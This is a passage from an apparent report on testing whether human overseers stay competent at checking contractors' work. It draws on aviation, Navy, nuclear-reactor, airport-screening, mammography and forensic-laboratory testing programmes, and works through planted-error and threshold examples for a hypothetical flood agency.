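The Casner study had no comparison group of pilots who flew by hand more often. Haslbeck and Hoermann supplied one in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 pilots from a European airline. The airline picked them at random from its short-haul and long-haul crews. A long-haul pilot spends many hours in the air but makes few landings, and so gets little practice in handling the aircraft. In a later analysis of the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, gave these averages:

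| Group | Pilots | Career flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director had failed. The simulator recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy best, and the long-haul pilots strayed further. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flight hours or years since flight school.

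The same research group had already compared the two extremes, probably including some of the same pilots. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, found that seven of 27 long-haul captains (26%) exceeded the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers (7%), even though the captains had more than four times as many flight hours. An airline that judged its pilots by experience would have ranked these two groups the wrong way round, and an agency that ranks its overseers by length of service could make the same mistake.

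Part of the gap may come from the aircraft. The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the A320 the short-haul pilots flew. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the licence limits are the same for both, but the researchers accept that they cannot fully separate the effects of aircraft and practice.

### Keeping track of practice

If recent practice matters this much, a regulator would want to know how much pilots get. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

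The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of those two restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in any. By then the FAA had issued a rule that would require airlines, by 2019, to train and test pilots on arrivals and departures flown by hand.

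Asking pilots about their manual flying would not have shown how well they could do it. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to the inspector general, 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where the licence standard was 4, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs.

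Monitoring can reduce practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they do not want to trigger alerts in the systems that record their flights. Overseers who expect a manager to hold every mistake against them may similarly avoid doing analysis themselves. An organization should keep records of practice separate from the scores it uses to decide who is fit to check work.

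### The US Navy's checks of junior bridge officers

In 2017 two ships of the US Pacific Fleet had fatal collisions. The Navy responded by testing officers of the deck, who are in charge of a ship's bridge during their watch. Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that between January and March 2018 assessors put 164 randomly selected officers, all on their first assignment at sea, through exercises in bridge simulators.

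Twenty-seven officers (16%) passed with no concerns, 108 (66%) with some concerns and 29 (18%) with significant concerns. If the officers were selected at random, Wilson's formula puts the share of all such officers who would have raised significant concerns at about 13% to 24%. According to Stars and Stripes' *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis*, many of the 164 could not demonstrate critical thinking and decision-making in dangerous situations. Like the 747 pilots, they had the most trouble with tasks that called for judgement.

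The Navy's existing records did not show this, because all 164 were qualified officers of the deck. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness*, ship captains granted the qualification on their own judgement after an officer had completed a list of required experiences, and the Navy gave them no common standard of skill. Officers in one of GAO's discussion groups said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea. Officials at the Navy's training school told GAO that the 29 should probably not have been qualified, since they had broken fundamental rules of ship-driving, among other problems.

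Two features of the design made the results hard to dismiss. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command assessed each test, so no captain was grading his own decision to qualify someone. The Navy also controlled who took part. The Washington Times (2018) reports that captains tried to put forward their "most seasoned" officers, but Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who ordered the review, refused because he wanted to test the most junior qualified ones. However, the U.S. Navy's *Surface Warfare* (2018) described the checks in February, while they were still going on, so officers tested later had time to prepare.

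When GAO visited the Navy's training school in February 2019, officials planned to wait until 2020 to repeat the checks, but they moved them up after GAO objected. They still planned to replace the checks after 2021 with a test at the end of a new course. GAO pointed out that testing officers right after training gives a less accurate picture of how well they perform at sea. For the same reason, the flood agency should not hold its drill on the last day of a forecasting course.

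### A permanent programme for reactor operators

The Navy started its checks after people had died, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators of American nuclear reactors to take tests for as long as they hold a licence. Part 55 of its regulations sets out a requalification programme that repeats at least every 24 months. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year, which covers tasks in the control room and around the plant. The NRC's examination standards set the pass mark for the written part at 80%. If an operator fails, the commission can require more training before they return to licensed duties.

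These tests put operators through emergencies that a well-run plant almost never has, so they exercise skills that would otherwise go unused, though they do not always take an aid away. A separate rule on everyday practice requires operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep a licence active. The flood agency could copy both, with a yearly test and a minimum number of forecasts per quarter.

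The weak point is that the plant's owner normally sets and marks the tests, and it has an interest in keeping its operators at work. NRC inspectors review the programme, and the commission can examine operators itself. It also scores plants' emergency drills.

### How drills mislead

A drill that people have rehearsed mostly tests their memory of it. The inspector general's report summarizes a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events both in the predictable form often used in airline training and in a less predictable form. The study found that the responses pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, in the Casner study, pilots who said they sometimes practised instrument failures handled the false readings no better than the rest. The flood agency therefore needs new storms of similar difficulty for its drills each year. It could also keep one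 old storm secret and give it only to people who have never seen it.

Testing only volunteers usually makes an organization look more competent than it is. The German researchers had the airline schedule pilots for the 57-pilot experiment because they expected skilled pilots to be more likely to volunteer. All 16 pilots in the Casner study were paid volunteers, so the average 747 pilot may have been worse at navigating without the computer than the results suggest.

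Allowing retakes can make a test lenient even if every attempt is marked correctly. Until 2018 the Navy let more senior officers, called department heads, retake the ship-handling test for future captains as many times as they needed. It then limited them to three attempts, and five of the 256 it assessed that year could not advance any further. Someone with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and an 83% chance in five (1 − 0.7⁵). An organization should record the result of the first attempt even if it allows more.

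Examiners may also allow the usual help during a test. An airline pilot authorized to conduct evaluations for the FAA told the inspector general that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The rules allowed this, so a pass is little evidence of whether the pilot can fly without an autopilot. Even strict examiners may disagree with one another. Haslbeck and colleagues measured deviations from the flight path partly because instructors' ratings of the same pilot can differ a good deal.

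The skills that are easiest to measure in a drill may not be the ones that matter most. FAA inspectors told the inspector general that they did not know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft, beyond listening for the calls that pilots make to each other. Poor monitoring had played a part in several recent accidents, but only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The auditors noted other ways to test it, such as measuring whether a pilot detects a change in the autopilot's settings.

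The predicted peak is easy to grade in the flood drill, but an overseer could get it right by applying a simple rule to the rainfall, without noticing that a river gauge had stopped working. The organizer should therefore ask which readings the overseer distrusted and grade that answer separately, as after a reproduction test.

### Skills that faded and skills that people never had

A low score on a drill does not show whether people have lost a skill or never had it. People whose skill has faded need regular practice, but those who never learned it need training first, because practice alone could leave them repeating the same mistakes.

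The Navy could begin to tell forgotten skills from skills never learned because it gave the same test to different groups. In May and July 2018 it tested 18 students who had just finished a trial version of a new ship-driving course and had never served at sea. In some cases they did better than qualified officers with over a year of sea experience. That suggests many of the qualified officers had never learned to drive a ship properly, rather than forgotten how. The comparison is rough, since there were only 18 students and their training was fresh. Before the collisions, junior officers received 174 hours of ship-driving training, and by 2021 the Navy planned to give them 535.

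In spring 2019 the Navy began testing another group of officers. The 38 it had assessed by July did no better than those tested in 2018. These 38 had taken their basic course in 2017, before the Navy changed it. Navy officials said they differed from the 2018 group only in being more aware of the importance of safe ship-driving, and that awareness evidently did not raise their scores.

In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with software to study aboard their first ship, saving about $50 million a year. GAO found in 2010 that the Navy had no measures of how this affected officers' performance, and the Navy went back to classroom and simulator training late that year. The 164 officers joined too late to take the software course, but some of the senior officers who taught them on board had probably taken it. Without scores from the time, nobody can tell how much that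 mattered.

The flood agency can separate the two problems by grouping its overseers according to whether they ever did the work. Suppose that 12 of the 20 made forecasts before the agency handed the job to the consultancy, and eight joined afterwards. Each takes four drills a year, and the agency then gives everyone a two-day refresher and tests them again. These results are invented:

| Group | Pass rate when the agency made its own forecasts | Pass rate this year | Pass rate after the refresher |
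|---|---|---|---|
| 12 former forecasters | 90% | 75% (36 of 48) | 90% |
| 8 later recruits | No score | 25% (8 of 32) | 30% |

The former forecasters have lost some skill but quickly regain it, so more frequent drills may be all they need. The recruits barely improve, because two days is too short to learn forecasting from scratch. The overall pass rate of 55% (44 of 80) is not representative of either group.

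The overall rate can also fall when nobody has got worse. If four of the former forecasters retire and the agency replaces them with recruits like the others, the expected passes are 24 of 32 for the remaining forecasters and 12 of 48 for the recruits, or 36 of 80 (45%) overall. A manager who saw only the drop from 55% to 45% might order more practice for everyone, when the agency needs to train its recruits or hire people who have made forecasts elsewhere.

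Long-haul captains flew fewer landings than short-haul first officers and had also left flight school longer ago, so comparing only those two groups could not show which difference mattered. Adding short-haul captains, who had long careers and plenty of recent practice, helped to separate the two. The flood agency could likewise look for a few overseers who still make forecasts, perhaps for a local river authority in their spare time.

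Casner and colleagues give a similar warning about their finding that pilots keep their handling skills. The finding assumes that pilots mastered those skills in the first place, and it might not hold for a generation whose training put less emphasis on them. Results from today's experienced overseers may also be a poor guide to how their successors will perform. Once the last former forecaster has retired, the agency's pass rate could settle at about 25%. Year-to-year comparisons would then show no decline, so the agency should test recruits when they arrive and again after training, and keep the old forecasters' scores as the standard.

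## Planted errors and cases with known answers

When an overseer approves a contractor's report, the organization usually cannot tell whether the report was sound or the overseer missed something. A second opinion does not settle this, because the organization has to judge that opinion too. The flood drill avoided the problem because what the river did was already known. Most reports have no known answer, but an organization can create one by changing a correct figure to a wrong one and recording the change. In a planted-error test, overseers review the altered report without knowing about the change, and anyone who can compare their comments with the record can score them.

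Writing a good planted error takes expertise, but the organization needs an expert for only a few weeks a year and can bring one in from elsewhere. The test's reliability therefore depends much less on the competence of the people being tested.

### Writing, hiding and removing the errors

If the national flood agency wants to know what share of the consultancy's errors its 20 overseers catch, it needs planted errors written by someone who neither reviews the consultancy's reports nor answers to the overseers' manager. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes such an arrangement at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mostly for the city's police. A quality division that reports directly to the executives prepares most of the test cases, but in the firearms section, the section's own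 managers make the test evidence, decide the expected result and judge whether the examiners reached it.

The planted errors should be of the same kinds as real ones. If half the errors in the agency's records are wrong input data, a quarter are poor assumptions and a quarter are omissions, the writer can use the same mix. But the records contain only errors that somebody noticed, and those were probably easier to notice. The writer should add errors that overseers missed and that were discovered later, such as an embankment recorded as half a metre too high.

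Difficulty is harder to match, because someone who knows where an error is will tend to find it obvious. How often people miss an error is a better guide to its difficulty than the opinion of the person who wrote it. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the baggage images that security screeners inspect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, rated each picture's difficulty by how often screeners had missed it over a year. Each picture had appeared 376 times on average. The flood agency will never have that many reviews of one error, but it can ask a few overseers at another agency to look for each error before using it.

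A report with a planted error must look like every other report. In Houston, analysts recognized some test cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together, or a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The quality staff then began to write messily or with their non-dominant hand. They also submit requests in the names of real officers who have agreed to this, and tell the officer afterwards in case an analyst calls with a question. The flood agency would also have to tell one person at the consultancy, because an overseer who finds the error may well ask the consultancy about it.

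The agency also needs to mix in reports that it knows are sound. Otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that overseers wrongly reject, shows whether this is happening. An ordinary report from the consultancy may contain a real error, so a report that staff have already reproduced is a better choice. The Houston laboratory includes legal substances in its drug tests.

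A planted error that gets past the overseers could lead the agency to build an embankment to the wrong height. The agency can avoid this by altering only the overseers' copy and giving the clean original to whoever makes the decision. The organizer records the original figure, the altered figure and the page in a register, and releases no approval until the clean version is back in place. At least two people should have access to the register in case one of them leaves. Houston's laboratory similarly has to keep its false fingerprint cases out of the state and federal databases. Its test prints come from its own staff, whom it has entered in the local police database under false names. The laboratory presents these prints as evidence from burglaries and other nonviolent crimes, because its examiners search only the local database for those.

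### Missing errors and being reluctant to object

A catch rate can fall because overseers have become worse at telling bad reports from sound ones, or because they have become less willing to reject a report when they are unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell items with an error from items without one. Response bias is how readily the person says that there is an error. (Doctors use the word "sensitivity" for the catch rate itself, which mixes the two.)

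Suppose that each year the agency's overseers review 40 reports with a planted error and 40 sound ones. This table shows one invented result for last year and two possible results for this year.

| | Errors caught | Sound reports rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1.68 | 0 |
| This year, if overseers are less able | 26 of 40 (65%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 0.77 | 0 |
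| This year, if overseers are more reluctant to object | 26 of 40 (65%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1.67 | 0.45 |

The last two columns come from these formulas:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the overseers are guessing, and a positive c means they lean towards approval.

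The catch rate drops to 65% in both versions of this year, but the remedies differ. Overseers who have become less able need practice or training. Those who have become more reluctant to object can still recognize a bad report, so the agency should ask whether managers have been discouraging objections or setting deadlines that leave no time to argue. The agency could not have told these cases apart if it had planted errors without adding sound reports.

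Response bias also explains why people miss more errors when errors are rare. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners detect fewer threats when few bags contain one because they become less inclined to report a threat. Similarly, an overseer who has approved fifty sound reports in a row may need stronger evidence before objecting to the next one. A test in which half the reports contain an error will therefore probably overstate the share of errors the same person catches in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

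### Threat images and covert tests at airports

Threat image projection partly offsets the rarity of real threats by showing screeners images of fictitious ones during ordinary work. The images and the feedback on their answers give screeners a reason to stay alert. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch less than a minimum share of these images must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

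At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the average hit rate was 88%. They had 51 of the airport's screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the picture did not fit into the baggage image properly or because no terrorist would put the item there. A gun lying on top of a small purse is an example. The share was 65% where the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% where it had added it to a bag or suitcase. The screeners may not notice all of this at work, since they called only 14% artificial when simply asked whether an image looked artificial in general.

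The researchers think the hit rate overstates how often screeners would find a real threat, because unrealistic images are probably easier to spot. They consider it more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test. But that only compares one test with another, and real bombs are too rare to check either score.

In a covert test, somebody carries a real object through the checkpoint. HSToday reported in 2015 that undercover testers posing as passengers had got fake explosives and other banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs or oversees the checkpoints, had caught about 4%. The figure came from a leak, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Roth, published only an unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of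 the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015). He told senators that the exact results were secret but "troubling and disappointing" (Roth, 2016).

The gap between 88% and 4% is far too large to blame on the screeners. The 88% measures how well people read an X-ray image, while the 4% also depends on the scanners, the software that flags possible threats, the procedures for following up an alarm and how cleverly the testers hid the object. A covert test is therefore better evidence about a whole checkpoint than about anyone who works there. If the testers carry only banned items, the test also can't measure the false-alarm rate.

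The TSA had long argued that its testers were harder to catch than real attackers. A former head of the agency told Congress in 2013 that they were "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were, as Good Morning America recounts. This is a fair reason not to read 4% as the chance of stopping an ordinary attacker, but a weaker reason to ignore a poor trend, because the testers had the same advantage each time. Roth (2015) told a House committee that covert tests of checked baggage in 2014 had found no improvement since 2009, although the government had invested more than $550 million over that period. The TSA also had no process for finding out why equipment had failed a test, so it couldn't easily tell whether better training or better machines would help.

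### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Breast screening has a similar problem with rare targets. In rich countries, cancer appears in about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened. *Look how far we have come*, a paper on training screening readers, explains that audits of real work can take years to show how well a reader is doing. The reader may also never learn about a cancer that appears after a woman's clear result.

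British readers of breast-screening X-rays take a regular test called PERFORMS. Twice a year, each reader receives 60 cases with known answers, confirmed by a biopsy or by at least three years of clear follow-up X-rays. About a third of the cases are cancers. The readers know they are being tested.

The scores separate groups that ought to differ. An abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016* (2016) reports that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 more experienced readers found 86%. The organizers can also aim a set at a particular weakness. In October 2021 they offered one focused on false alarms, because readers were recalling too many healthy women. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), another collection of conference abstracts, reports that the 317 readers who took the tests before and after this set had a significantly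 lower recall rate afterwards. This is an improvement only if they still found as many cancers.

Individual PERFORMS scores are only weakly related to real-life reading, so the same abstract is too generous in describing the test as an accurate reflection of it. For 452 readers in England, the correlation between test results and real screening from 2013 to 2016 was 0.18 for cancers found and 0.15 for women recalled, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The test was better at identifying a weak group. The 56 readers who had done unusually badly on at least one set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for everybody else.

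Part of the weak correlation may come from chance variation in the real-life figures. A reader who did the minimum of 4,500 first readings in those three years would find about 35 cancers, and luck alone could easily change that by six in either direction. Even a perfect test would correlate poorly with figures that vary this much.

*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and Smith, 2017) found that the mix of cases in a test also affects how closely its scores match clinical performance. American radiologists read test sets of about 110 cases, and their scores were compared with their clinical work. When a set had 15 cancers that were hard to see, the correlation was up to 0.46 for finding cancers and 0.24 for correctly clearing healthy women. When it had 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. A flood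 agency should therefore plant a few subtle errors, even though a test full of obvious ones would give it more data.

### Blind samples in a crime laboratory

*Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* lists four reasons why a test set may not match real work: the scrutiny people feel, the artificial setting, the simplified answers, and the number of abnormal cases. Forensic laboratories face the same difficulty because they usually test analysts with vendor-made samples that everyone recognizes as tests. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that researchers have criticized such tests as too easy and found that analysts may behave differently during them. In 1977 a national study sent laboratories both open tests and samples disguised as routine work. According to Hundl and colleagues, the laboratories made more false negatives and more false positives on the disguised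 samples.

Houston's programme tries to remove this effect by hiding the tests. By 2018 it aimed for tests to make up about 5% of each section's monthly cases. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 test cases and completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognized 51 of them. An analyst who spots a test case gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays $1. The reward matters because if analysts recognized tests without reporting them, the results would look more realistic than they are.

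These cases are probably closer to real work than the other tests in this section, since most of the analysts could not tell them from real cases. Nobody can confirm this by comparing scores, because the true answer in a real criminal case is usually unknown. The test cases may still be easier, for instance because each DNA sample comes from one person, while real evidence can contain a mixture.

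A perfect record is also weaker evidence of competence than it seems. The firearms section completed only 25 test cases, and its examiners recognized three of them as tests. If they made mistakes in 13% of cases, they would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing the other 22 without one. A result can also be "satisfactory" when the laboratory did not find the right answer. A fingerprint examiner passes if the database search fails to list the right person among its candidates, which is fair to the examiner but hides the system's miss. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint test. The laboratory added another check, but the case did not count against its record. An organization should decide beforehand what counts as a catch and record partial failures separately.

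The programme can show that an analyst is getting worse only once that analyst fails, and none did. Its main use so far has been to find weak procedures. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a similar programme needs at least two full-time staff.

### Estimating how many errors remain

An overseer's catch rate also allows an estimate of how many real errors a contractor has made. Software engineers borrowed the idea from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the suggestion of adding known errors to a program before testing it. If testers find s of the S planted errors and also find n real ones, the estimate is:

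total real errors = n × S ÷ s

The earlier equation for reported faults can be rearranged to estimate the total number of real errors, using the share of planted errors caught, s ÷ S, as the catch rate. Suppose the flood agency plants 40 errors in a set of reports, and its overseers catch 32 of them along with 96 real errors. The estimated total is 96 × 40 ÷ 32 = 120 real errors, so about 24 are still in the reports.

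The formula assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the agency's planted errors were too easy and the overseers catch only 60% of the consultancy's errors, then the total is 96 ÷ 0.6 = 160, and 64 remain. If the planted errors are too hard, the formula overestimates how many errors remain and makes the consultancy look worse than it is.

Researchers have tested on software whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, with mixed results. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 408 versions of 17 programs that did the same job, each version containing one planted error. Planted and existing errors were about equally difficult to find overall, but difficulty varied widely among errors of the same type, and a planted error occasionally corrected an existing one. Andrews et al. concluded that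 faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. An agency therefore can't assume that an experienced writer will plant errors of the right difficulty, and should treat estimates based on them as rough.

The estimate is even rougher when the numbers are small. In an example from the Air Force report, a program has 80 real errors and testers plant 20 more. A tester finds 25 errors, 6 of them planted, so the estimate of real errors is 19 × 20 ÷ 6 = 63. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105.

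Software testing also shows how planted errors can end up in a released program. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, works through a project in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The formula gives an estimated total of 300 real faults, so 81 remain. The testers also missed 27 planted faults. If the team ships the program without consulting its register of planted faults, these will make up a quarter of the 108 faults left in it.

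### How many planted errors it takes to see a decline

The invented fall from 32 catches to 26 could be chance. If the overseers' true catch rate were the same in both years, two samples of 40 errors would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13). Even if the true rate had dropped from 80% to 65%, comparing 40 errors from each year would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

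The agency can work out beforehand how many errors it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂, the number in each period is:

(1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the usual standard of significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop from 0.80 to 0.65 takes about 138 planted errors in each period. Forty are enough only if the catch rate falls to about 0.50.

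An agency that receives 240 analyses a year would have difficulty planting 138 errors. At Houston's rate of 5%, it would alter 12 analyses a year and need more than eleven years. If it altered 138 in one year, more than half of the analyses would be tests, so the overseers would soon notice and the test would no longer resemble ordinary work.

An open test set like PERFORMS can supply most of the data. Each of the 20 overseers could review seven short extracts that contain an error and seven that are sound. At half an hour per extract, this takes 140 hours, compared with up to 750 for the reproduction test, and gives 140 attempts to catch a planted error. The agency should spread a larger collection of errors among the overseers, because if all 20 got the same seven, one unusually easy error would raise every score. It should also keep the difficulty the same from year to year.

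The 12 hidden errors are still worth planting because they show whether the open test overstates the overseers' ability. If the overseers catch 80% of the errors in the open test but only 5 of the 12 hidden ones, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since people with a true rate of 80% would do that badly about 4 times in 1,000. More likely, the overseers can find errors when they know they are being tested but have stopped looking for them in ordinary reports.

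## Setting thresholds and acting on the results

Suppose the national flood agency's catch rate drops from 80% to 70%. The head of oversight thinks this year's planted errors were harder. The finance director points out that the staffing ratio has not changed. The chief executive, who has already promised to cut two posts, wants to wait for another year's figures. Any of them might be right, but each also knows which answer would suit them. The agency will find it easier to judge the result fairly if it decides before the test which score would cause concern, who will hear about it and what will happen next.

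### Choosing the thresholds

The threshold should be low enough that bad luck rarely pushes a score below it, but high enough that a real decline usually does. The agency's open planted-error test gives its overseers 140 attempts to catch an error. Suppose they have caught 80% over several years. If the agency sets the threshold at 73%, overseers who are still that good will score below it about 3 times in 100. Overseers whose true rate has dropped to 70% will score below it about 80% of the time, and those at 65% almost always will. If the agency has only one earlier year of results, the 80% is itself uncertain and the threshold is less reliable.

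Percentages work badly for small tests. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association, made this point when it proposed emergency planning measures for companies applying for new licences, which would have fewer drill results than existing plants. In the flood agency's hidden test of 12 errors, a single catch moves the score by about 8 percentage points, so a limit is clearer as a count. Overseers with a true rate of 80% would catch six or fewer errors about 2% of the time. If their true rate fell to 50%, they would still do so only about 61% of the time, so the test reliably detects only very large declines.

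Staffing thresholds need to apply to total cuts since a fixed date. Suppose the agency sends the board any proposal to remove more than 10% of its overseers. A manager could shrink a team from 20 to 15 by removing one post a year for five years, without ever reaching that limit. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors on the British licence condition about organizational capability, calls this "salami slicing". ONR also expects a plant's periodic safety review to consider the cumulative effect of organizational changes, according to its *Organisational change* (2024).

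An agency could also copy its thresholds from similar organizations, but if those organizations outsourced the same work at the same time, a weak score may look normal.

### How the NRC responds to a reactor's results

The NRC has used fixed thresholds in its reactor oversight process since 2000. The process judges how safely a company runs a plant, which is broader than whether it can oversee contractors, but an organization could use the same kind of rules for either. Companies report performance indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors add findings from their visits. Each result gets a colour: green for normal performance, white for performance outside the normal range but still acceptable, yellow for a significant loss of safety margin, and red for an unacceptable loss.

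The colours place the plant in a column of the "Action Matrix", which sets out the response. The NRC (2026) issued the current version in May:

| Column | Results | Who meets the company | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, apart from any White findings the company identified itself | Nobody | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other White results | A branch chief or division director | Inspects the company's analysis of the cause |
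| 3 | One Yellow | The head of the NRC region | Also checks independently how far the problem extends |
| 4 | More than one Yellow, or one Red | The NRC's top staff official | Broad inspection, an assessment of safety culture and written commitments; possibly orders |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can protect the public | The top staff official and the commissioners | Orders a shutdown |

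A plant can't leave a column just because its score recovers. If a White indicator returns to Green before the NRC has inspected, the NRC opens a substitute White finding, and the plant stays in its column until an inspection satisfies the NRC. Without such a rule, the flood agency's score could recover by luck after a bad year, and the agency could never learn what went wrong.

To depart from the matrix, an NRC regional office must write down what the matrix requires, what it proposes instead and why. The top staff official must approve the request and inform the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the document unless it contains sensitive information. A deviation can change the response but not the column. A flood agency could use the same procedure when its chief executive wants to go ahead with staff cuts after a bad score, with the board approving the exception.

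The agency should not copy the matrix's rule that a plant with several White results stays in Column 2, although the company has to look for a common cause if the results fall in the same safety area. The inspectors who audited British Energy became suspicious because many modest problems looked alike. Loss of oversight competence is likely to appear in the same way, so the agency should treat two White results from different kinds of indicator as a Yellow.

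### The emergency drill indicator

One of the NRC's indicators covers emergency drills. Staff have to classify how serious the emergency is, notify the authorities and recommend how to protect the public, and each of these tasks counts as an opportunity. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

drill performance = tasks done accurately and on time ÷ all opportunities × 100

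The score covers drills, exercises and real emergencies over the past eight quarters. A score below 90% is White and one below 70% is Yellow. The NRC set no Red band because it thought inspectors should assess such poor performance.

The NRC based these thresholds on rough data. It used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and assumed success at every task for which inspectors recorded no problem. That gave 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, or a 96% success rate. NRC staff then used the square root of the average success rate, 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, while acknowledging that this might not be rigorous. One standard deviation below the average was about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%, and three below was about 67%, which they rounded up to 70%.

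The usual formula gives a much smaller standard deviation. The NRC expected about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over two years:

√(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 120) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A threshold of 90% is therefore lenient. A plant whose failure rate doubled from 4% to 8% would still score Green about five times out of six. This calculation treats each task as independent, and scores would vary more if failures clustered in one bad drill. The NRC also wanted to leave companies room to correct problems themselves.

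The two-year average also delays the warning. Suppose a plant has 15 opportunities a quarter, and its success rate drops from a steady 96% to 80% and stays there. After three quarters the average is exactly 90%, so the indicator doesn't turn White until the fourth. The NRC originally proposed a separate six-month threshold, which would have reacted sooner, but dropped it partly because six months provided too few data. To see a drop sooner, the flood agency can show each quarter's score next to the average while using only the average as a trigger.

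### A response plan for the flood agency

The agency could adapt the NRC's system like this:

| Level | Trigger | Who hears | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Every result is within its limit | The board, once a year | Normal testing |
| White | One result is outside its limit | The chief engineer, within a week | Repeat the test with new material within three months, look for the cause and remove no overseer posts in the meantime |
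| Yellow | The repeat confirms the problem, or two different kinds of indicator are White | The chief executive and board, within two weeks | Halt staff cuts and new outsourcing, give overseers more practice and have outside specialists recheck a sample of approved reports |
| Red | Overseers catch fewer than half the errors in the open test | The board and the ministry that funds the agency, at once | Accept no report on which lives depend until outside reviewers have checked it, and start hiring people who have done the work |

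Halting outsourcing keeps the agency from handing over work that its overseers need for practice. Outside reviewers protect the public from a bad report but don't restore the agency's competence, so the agency should keep the level at Red until its own staff pass a new test. It should also arrange for reviewers in advance, because specialists may be hard to find at short notice.

The agency should act on some results without waiting for a percentage. If an overseer approves a real report with an error that would have left a town unprotected, the agency should investigate that week.

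### When the indicators disagree

If the staffing ratio holds steady while the catch rate falls, the agency should rely on the catch rate, because the ratio does not change when recruits replace veterans. The agency should first check that the errors were no harder to catch than last year's, then use the false-alarm rate to distinguish whether staff have become less able to spot errors or more reluctant to object. Hiring more people with the same skills would improve the ratio without fixing either problem.

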